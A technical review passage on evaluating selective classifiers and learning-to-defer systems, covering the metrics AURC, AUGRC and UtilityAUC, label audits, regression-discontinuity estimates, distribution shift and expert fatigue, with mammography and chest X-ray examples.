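F and G separate right from wrong answers equally well when measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Both score 50%, no better than random, because each gives the right answer the higher confidence in three of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. By AURC, however, F is well below random and G is above it.

Zhou and colleagues show that AURC is a weighted error rate, in which the weight of an error depends only on how its input ranks by confidence. The weight rises steeply near the most confident inputs. With 1,000 inputs, an error on the most confident one adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error on the one ranked in the middle.

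Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this weighting is a mistake. The error rate among accepted inputs, or selective risk, is the right figure for a patient whose film the system has already accepted at a known cut-off. But an average over all cut-offs is supposed to describe the system before it has accepted anything. They say this average should use generalized risk, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, c(1 − A). When F accepts only its most confident input, the selective risk is 100%, but the generalized risk is 20%.

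They set five requirements for a measure that covers all cut-offs. It should depend on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. It should improve whenever either of these improves while the other stays the same. It should measure ranking quality as AUROC does, by how far the order is from the best one. It should accept any confidence score, including one from outside the classifier, and it should work with error measures other than simple right or wrong. By their account, AURC fails the second and third requirements, and AUROC fails the first because it ignores the classifier's accuracy.

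Their replacement is the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, AUGRC. For right-or-wrong errors it has a simple form:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × A0(1 − A0) + (1 − A0)²/2

F and G both have a full-coverage accuracy A0 of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.5, so each has an AUGRC of 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. With AUGRC, an error on the most confident of 1,000 inputs counts only twice as much as an error on the input ranked in the middle by confidence.

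Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets, and the rankings were stable when they resampled the test data. On CIFAR-10, one method had a more accurate classifier and a better confidence ranking than another, but a worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors, all among its most confident 27% of images, accounted for much of the harm to its AURC. Those four images were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test set.

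The changed rankings show that the choice of measure matters, but not which measure is right. The right measure depends on the requirements, which a user could reasonably reject. For example, someone who will accept only the safest few percent of answers wants confident errors to weigh heavily. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to the relevant coverages when a team knows which ones it won't use.

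### How AUGRC has fared since

AURC and AUGRC can lead to the same conclusions, as they did in *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), which compares two ways of scoring the answers of image-and-text models.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that, by the formula, AUGRC must rank two confidence scores exactly as AUROC does if they belong to the same classifier, because A0 is then the same for both. AUGRC therefore adds information to the AUROC comparison only when the classifiers differ in accuracy.

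Comparing classifiers by AUGRC also takes more labelled data than comparing them by accuracy. If two classifiers give the same answer on an input, its label can't affect which is more accurate. But if that answer is wrong, it adds more to the AUGRC of the classifier that accepts the input earlier. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, found that labelling only the inputs on which the classifiers disagreed was always enough to identify the more accurate one, but never enough to tell which had the lower AUGRC. That took 56% to 57% of all labels on average, even when the labels were chosen with hindsight. Kuboyama also notes that the method of calculating the area can change which system ranks higher. For F and G, joining the points with straight lines gives the 0.20 above, while a plain average of the five generalized risks gives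 0.24. The gap between the two methods grows with the classifier's error rate, so the choice of method matters when two classifiers differ in accuracy.

### Errors of unequal cost

AURC and AUGRC in their usual form count every error alike. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, propose a measure for language models that doesn't. A right answer earns 1 point, and so does a refusal when the question has no proper answer. A wrong answer loses L points, where L differs between questions, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. If p is the model's chance of being right on an answerable question, the best policy is to answer when:

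p ≥ (L − 2)/(1 + L)

For a harmless mistake with an L of 2, the model should always answer. If L is 5, it should answer only when it is at least 50% sure, and if L is 20, only when it is at least 86% sure.

To set L for 15,000 questions, language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm. The measure, UtilityAUC, keeps the model's highest-scoring responses, replaces the rest with refusals, and averages the points over every possible cut-off. It then rescales the average so that the worst possible system gets 0 and the best gets 1.

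A more accurate model didn't always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 declined more of the questions it should have declined, and it scored slightly higher, at 0.735 against 0.730. MiMo V2.5 answered 49.9% of the questions without reasoning first and 68.9% with it. Reasoning raised its accuracy on answerable questions by 13 points, but the model declined far fewer of the unanswerable ones, and its score fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

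These results depend on the penalty of 2 and on the models' judgments about harm, although Lei and colleagues checked a selection of those judgments against human ones. The main comparison gave every answer the same confidence score, because internal confidence was hard to obtain from commercial models. It therefore tests when the models answer, but provides little information about how well they rank their answers.

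### The gap to a perfect ordering

Like A, AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the ranking. One way to separate the two is to compare the curve with that of a perfect ranking of the same answers, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. The perfect ranking's A is 100% until coverage c reaches A0, and A0/c after that. The distance between the two curves at a given coverage is the selective classification gap, and its average over all coverages is the excess AURC.

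One version of the molecule software of Jürgens and colleagues put the right molecule first for only 13.1% of spectra, so even a rejector that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have an AURC of about 0.60. They rescale AURC so that this perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1. On this scale, plain confidence got 0.366. The best score, which measures how uncertain five networks together are about the candidate molecules, got 0.347. Scores based on uncertainty about the molecule's individual features got above 0.9, hardly better than random.

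Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap to five causes:

- Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would sometimes be wrong on them.
- The classifier may be too simple for the task.
- Its confidence may put inputs in the wrong order.
- The test set is finite, which adds random error.
- Training may stop short of the best solution, or the inputs may have changed since training.

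They prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms, one for each cause. The sum doesn't divide a measured gap into exact shares, because it is an upper bound and one change can affect several terms.

A at a given coverage depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so recalibrating the scores without changing their order doesn't close the gap. Recalibration, a common remedy, adjusts the scores so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot tested its effect on the gap with three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that can reorder inputs slightly, improved the calibration but left the gap nearly unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the inputs, reduced the gap most. More flexible networks also had smaller gaps, while noisier labels and changed inputs made the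 gap larger.

A large gap therefore doesn't prove that the ranking is bad. In the three-group example, A0 is 82%, so a perfect ranking would give an A of 100% at both 60% and 80% coverage. The gap is 5 points for policy X and 11.25 for policy Y, yet both policies use the best ranking possible for a rejector that knows only the group. The gap also grows from X to Y although the ranking is the same, so it can't be used to compare points at different coverages.

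### System accuracy against coverage

None of these measures uses the expert's answers. AUGRC comes closest to measuring the whole system. If the expert is never wrong, the system's error rate, 1 − S, is the share of all inputs that are accepted and misclassified, and AUGRC is the average of that rate over all coverages. A real expert can also make errors on deferred inputs, which AUGRC does not count.

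A single cost for rejection can still favour the policy with lower system accuracy. Under policy X, the expert is wrong on 25% of the inputs she receives, so a designer might set the cost k to 0.25. The cost condition then favours X, because 0.25 is below 0.3. But Y has the higher system accuracy, 89% compared with 87%. This happens because the 25% is an average over groups 2 and 3, while the two policies differ only on group 2, where she is wrong 40% of the time.

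For a system with an expert, the matching plot shows system accuracy S against coverage c, using the earlier formula S = cA + (1 − c)E. The curve runs from the accuracy of the expert alone at zero coverage to that of the classifier alone at full coverage. A straight line between these two ends shows the accuracy of random deferral, so the curve's height above the line shows how much accuracy is gained by choosing which inputs to defer.

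Two rejectors that share a classifier and an expert give the same system accuracy when they accept every input or none, and can differ only in between. In the three-group example, one rejector might first defer the inputs on which the classifier is least accurate. Another might start with those on which the expert has the largest advantage, deferring group 3, then group 1, then group 2. The table is based on the assumption that a rejector that defers only part of a group picks those inputs at random.

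| Coverage | A, least accurate first | A, largest advantage first | S, least accurate first | S, largest advantage first | S, random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | undefined | undefined | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 20% | 95% | 70% | 85% | 86% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 95% | 86.7% | 87% | 88% | 82.8% |
| 80% | 88.75% | 88.75% | 89% | 89% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

At every coverage between 0% and 80%, the first rejector has the higher A and the lower S. AURC and AUGRC would both rank it higher, although it never makes the whole system more accurate than the other does. The risk–coverage curve would be enough to choose between them only if the expert were about equally accurate on all inputs.

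The plot also helps to choose the coverage. Both curves peak at 80% coverage, so that is the best choice if only accuracy matters. If one expert reading is as bad as a fraction f of an error, the best coverage c is the one that maximizes S − f(1 − c). Lowering coverage from 100% to 80% defers 20% of inputs and raises S by 7 points, which is 0.35 more right answers per reading. Deferring group 3 is therefore worthwhile if f is below 0.35, but deferring more is never worthwhile because it lowers S.

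## Can the three accuracies be measured once the system is in use?

In a test set, every input comes with the right answer, the classifier's answer and the expert's answer. A hospital's daily records contain only the classifier's answer for an accepted film, and often only the radiologist's answer for a deferred one. The log of decisions is enough to calculate the coverage, c, but measuring anything else requires labels, meaning right answers from another source, such as a biopsy, a later scan or a panel of readers.

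| To measure | Answers to record | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | None | None |
| Accepted accuracy, A | Classifier's, on accepted inputs | A sample of accepted inputs |
| System accuracy, S | Final answers | Samples of accepted and deferred inputs, independent of the expert |
| Error-detection accuracy, Q | Classifier's, on all sampled inputs | The same as for S |
| Choice accuracy, R | Classifier's and expert's, on all sampled inputs | The same as for S |

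R is the most expensive, because the expert must also read a sample of the films that the system was supposed to spare her.

### The expert's answer as the truth

The easiest label to get for a deferred film is the radiologist's own answer, but treating it as correct sets her measured accuracy on deferred films, E, to 100%. For policy X in the three-group example, the system's accuracy, S, would then be measured as 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4, or 97%, when it is really 87%. If there are only two possible answers, the classifier agrees with the expert on 216 of the 400 deferred inputs, so its accuracy on them, D, would be measured as 54% instead of 62.5%. The gain from deferring would then appear to be 18.4 points instead of 5.

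Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, used 114,229 past screening mammograms from one institution. They counted a case as positive if a biopsy confirmed breast cancer within 12 months, so the labels don't rely on one radiologist's reading. They then simulated a system in which an AI model clears the women with the lowest risk scores and radiologists read the rest. At a cut-off of 0.20, the model clears 85,220 mammograms, 223 of them from women with cancer, so A is 99.74%.

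Using the radiologists' original decisions as the truth would have made A 93.0%. The radiologists had recalled 5,803 of the cleared women who turned out not to have cancer, and each would have counted as a model error. They had not recalled 82 of the 223 women with cancer, and each would have counted as a success for the model.

The hospital has to wait a year for each label from follow-up, and the study had to leave out women without complete follow-up. The labels can also be wrong, because a woman with a slow-growing cancer counts as healthy if nobody notices it within the year.

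### Auditing accepted inputs

To measure A, a hospital can draw accepted films at random, have them labelled by people who can't see the classifier's answers, and count how many answers were right. For a margin of error h at 95% confidence, the number of labels needed is roughly:

n = 1.96² × A(1 − A)/h²

If A is near 99% and the margin is half a percentage point, n is about 1,520. If A is 95%, the same margin requires about 7,300. The total number of accepted films hardly affects n unless the audit covers a large part of them, so small sites have to audit the largest share of their films. The Singapore polyclinic with the AI triage pilot takes at most 450 chest X-rays a month. If a classifier answered 70% of them, an audit of 1,520 would have to include every accepted film for almost five months.

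An audit of that size would find only about 15 errors, so the formula is approximate. If it found exactly 15 errors, a more careful calculation would put A between about 98.4% and 99.4%.

Some hospitals may only need to show that A is at least 99%. An audit of 299 films with no errors shows this at 95% confidence. But a classifier with a true A of 99.5% would pass such an audit only 22% of the time, so a failed audit is weak evidence that A is below 99%.

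The rejector's scores can reduce the number of labels an audit needs. Suppose 90% of accepted films have an error rate of 0.5%, and the remaining 10%, those closest to the cut-off, have an error rate of 5.5%, so A is 99%. If the hospital takes about a quarter of its sample from the borderline films, it needs about 1,140 labels instead of 1,520 for the same precision. It must weight the two groups by their true shares, or the extra borderline films will make its estimate of A too low.

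Labels that arrive without an audit, such as those from complaints or repeat visits, come from an unrepresentative set of films, but statisticians can sometimes correct for this. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives a way to estimate how a fixed model will perform on a new population when only a selected part of the old one has labels. The method assumes that, for a given kind of input, each answer has the same chance of being right in both populations. Such corrections generally need some labelled examples of every kind of input. If labels come only from deferred films and the rejector uses a fixed cut-off, there are no labels for the kinds of film the classifier keeps, and only a random audit can supply them.

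### Why an accuracy audit can miss rare errors

In the mammography study, 0.26% of the women the model cleared had cancer. A random audit of 1,520 cleared cases would include about four women with cancer, too few to estimate how many cancers the system misses. Finding 100 would require auditing about 38,000 cleared cases.

Accuracy can also rise while the rare errors become more common. If a recall counts as an answer of "cancer" and anything else as "no cancer", the radiologists alone were right on 91.8% of the mammograms, based on the counts that Bernstein and colleagues publish. If the model cleared 75% of the caseload and the radiologists made the same decisions as before on the rest, S would be 96.8%, but missed cancers would rise from 148 to 289, out of 864. S rises because the model avoids thousands of unnecessary recalls, far more than the 141 extra missed cancers.

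### Running the classifier silently

To measure Q, the hospital also needs the classifier's answers on deferred films. It can usually run the classifier on these films and store the results. The radiologist shouldn't see these answers, because they could influence hers, and E would then no longer be her own accuracy.

Once the hospital has both the expert's and the classifier's answers on file, it can find out whether deferring helps by labelling only the deferred films on which they disagree. The gain from deferring is (1 − c)(E − D), and a film on which the two agree adds equally to E and D. Under policy X, they disagree on 184 of the 400 deferred inputs. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the two is right each time, the expert on 117 inputs and the classifier on 67. The difference of 50, divided by 400, gives the 12.5 points by which E exceeds D. But measuring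 E, D, Q and S still requires labels on a random sample that includes the agreements, since the expert and the classifier can agree on a wrong answer.

An accurate estimate of S may depend more on the deferred films than on the accepted ones. Suppose coverage is 70%, an audit of 1,520 accepted films gives an A of 99%, and an audit of 300 deferred films gives an E of 90%. S is then 96.3%, with a margin of about 1.1 points. Nearly all of that margin comes from the audit of deferred films, so the next labels should go to them.

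### Deferral as a treatment

Palomba and colleagues evaluate deferral as medical researchers evaluate a drug, by asking what would have happened to the same input without it. When the expert's and the classifier's answers are both recorded for a deferred input, the effect of deferring it is 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the classifier is right, and 0 otherwise. The average over all deferred inputs is E − D. This average doesn't measure how the expert would have done on the accepted inputs, because only deferred inputs have both answers.

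They estimated this average on four real datasets, using the most accurate of seven deferral systems on each. For small photographs with human labels, the expert's advantage was 1.9 percentage points when the system deferred everything and 26.5 points when it deferred only the 10% it ranked highest. The expert would therefore have to label about 53 photographs for each additional right answer if the system deferred everything, and about four if it deferred only the top 10%. For tweets, the advantage rose similarly, from 1.9 to 29.5 points.

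The exception was a set of galaxy images. At coverages below 70%, the expert was less accurate than the classifier on the deferred images. At 80% and 90% coverage the expert seemed slightly better, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. On chest X-rays, deferring at 80% coverage raised accuracy on deferred films by 26.2 points for men, while the effect for women was smaller and not significant. The test set had only about 880 films, with about 180 deferred at that coverage, so the result for women may reflect a lack of data.

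### Comparing inputs at the cut-off

Sometimes nobody can run the classifier on deferred films, perhaps because each run is expensive or because an outside auditor has no access to it. No film then has both answers. Palomba and colleagues turn to regression discontinuity, a method that economists use to study rules with a sharp cut-off, such as scholarships for everyone above a certain exam mark. It works as follows:

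1. Sort the labelled films by the rejector's score.
2. On the accepted side, fit a line to the classifier's accuracy, giving more weight to films near the cut-off.
3. Do the same for the expert's accuracy on the deferred side.
4. Extend both lines to the cut-off and subtract the classifier's value from the expert's.

If the classifier's line reaches the cut-off at 88% and the expert's at 93%, the expert is 5 points more accurate on borderline films, and deferring a few more would raise S. The method measures none of the three accuracies and gives no information about films far from the cut-off. It still needs labels on both sides of the cut-off, so it replaces the silent run but not the audit.

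Those labels have to come from a narrow band of films. A hospital would need at least 260 labelled films close to the cut-off on each side to distinguish a 5-point difference from zero. This helps explain why most estimates on real data were inconclusive. One clear result came from the tweets, where the expert was 34.8 points more accurate at a cut-off set for 90% coverage.

The method assumes that both accuracies change gradually around the cut-off. An expert who takes extra care with deferred films could break this assumption, and there is some evidence that people perform differently when they know a model has deferred a case to them. Palomba and colleagues suggest three checks. The number of films shouldn't jump at the cut-off, as it might if someone were adjusting scores to get films across it. Traits fixed beforehand, such as the patient's age, shouldn't jump there either. The method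 also shouldn't find an effect at false cut-offs placed elsewhere. A failed check counts against the assumption, but passing all three doesn't prove it.

### When the inputs change

Coverage and A can change after launch even if the classifier and the rejector stay the same. Policy Y accepts groups 1 and 2 and defers group 3. Suppose the number of inputs in each group, out of 1,000, changes from 600, 200 and 200 to 400, 200 and 400. Coverage falls from 80% to 60%, so the expert has twice as many inputs to read. A falls from 88.75% to 86.7%, and S falls from 89% to 88%.

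In the chest X-ray studies reviewed in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, coverage (the share of X-rays that the software could handle alone) ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. Most of the variation came from whether the patients were a general population or a higher-risk group, so a hospital can't assume that its own coverage will match a figure from a different kind of population. Coverage was 54.8% in the largest recent study, which used real-world data on more than half a million X-rays.

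A change in coverage is at least visible in the log. A classifier that stays confident on inputs it no longer handles well is a worse problem. Rabanser and Papernot found the wider gap to a perfect ranking on changed inputs both for corrupted photographs and for tissue images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. In the Columbia River study by Yu and colleagues, Chow's rule accepted most predictions even at the new station where the classifier did worst, and at least 73% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

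Detecting a fall like this requires fresh labels, and with small audits it takes time. If a hospital audits 100 accepted films a week, it should find about one error a week when A is 99% and three when A is 97%. But even at 99%, three or more errors will occur by chance in about one week in thirteen, so the hospital has to combine several weeks of audits before it can be confident that A has fallen.

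### When the experts change

A rejector can change the expert's accuracy by changing her work. In the mammography simulation, clearing the low-risk cases raises the share of cancers among the mammograms the radiologist reads from 0.76% to 2.2%. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists might catch more of the cancers they used to miss, because they have fewer cases to read and expect more of them to be positive. They might also recall more healthy women.

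The effect could determine whether the system is safe. At a stricter cut-off of 0.05, the model clears 36% of mammograms, including 30 from women whose cancers the radiologists had caught. The mammograms it leaves to the radiologists include 129 cancers that they had missed. If they now caught 30% of these, the system would catch more cancers than before. If they caught only 10%, it would miss 17 more. They would need to catch about 23% to break even. Bernstein and colleagues chose the 10% and 30% for illustration and say the true figure is unknown. It cannot be measured from past readings.

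Too many deferrals may have the opposite effect. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model an expert whose accuracy rises briefly as she warms up, then falls as she receives more cases in a session. With one of their settings and a session of 100 cases, she would be right about 96% of the time after 20 deferred cases but only about 73% after 60, so a value of E measured at 80% coverage won't hold at 40%. They report that a rejector that tracks her workload is more accurate, at equal coverage, than methods that assume a fixed expert. But the fatigue curve is an assumption taken from psychology, and the experts in the tests are simulated.

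Mou and colleagues found nine crowdworkers who had passed the attention checks while labelling the CIFAR-10H photographs, but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions. They then replayed 200 actual answers from each of three annotators in the original order. The rejector that tracks the expert's recent record raised S by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points compared with an ordinary one. Only the first two gains were statistically significant.

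To keep that record up to date, someone has to verify the expert's answers soon after she gives them. Without this feedback, the rejector lost at most 0.36 points of S, because it had already learned how her accuracy usually declines. Feedback helped more when her accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But a system that rarely defers won't detect when she recovers, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional extra input to check.

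An expert's overall accuracy can't be used in place of E, even if she never tires. In simulations in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the experts were more accurate on the inputs they received than on average, because the system had learned which inputs each one handled well. Under policy X, experts are less accurate on the inputs they receive than on average.

Experts may also be unavailable, for example at night or on a day off, and a jointly trained classifier is then a poor substitute. Alves and colleagues argue that this makes joint training unsuitable for real use. They train the classifier separately and let the hospital or company set each expert's capacity when the system is in use.

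### What to report

A report on a deferral system should state:

- Coverage, and the number of accepted inputs behind A. Without them, a rejector that keeps only a few easy inputs can look excellent.
- How the audited inputs were chosen, how many there were, and the margin of error. A short run of lucky cases can otherwise pass for an A of 100%.
- Where the labels came from. This exposes an S that counts every answer by the expert as right.
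- E and D on the same deferred inputs. If D is higher, deferring makes the final answers worse.
- The definition of rejector accuracy, with the score for never deferring. A high Q may only mean that the classifier rarely errs.
- S for the classifier alone, the expert alone and random deferral at the same coverage. A strong expert can hide a rejector that chooses no better than chance.
- Errors by class and by group, including those on accepted inputs. In the mammography simulation, S rose by 5 points while the number of missed cancers almost doubled.
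- The dates, the population and the expert's workload. Figures from an earlier mix of patients, or from a radiologist who read 20 films a day, may not apply to one who now reads 60.
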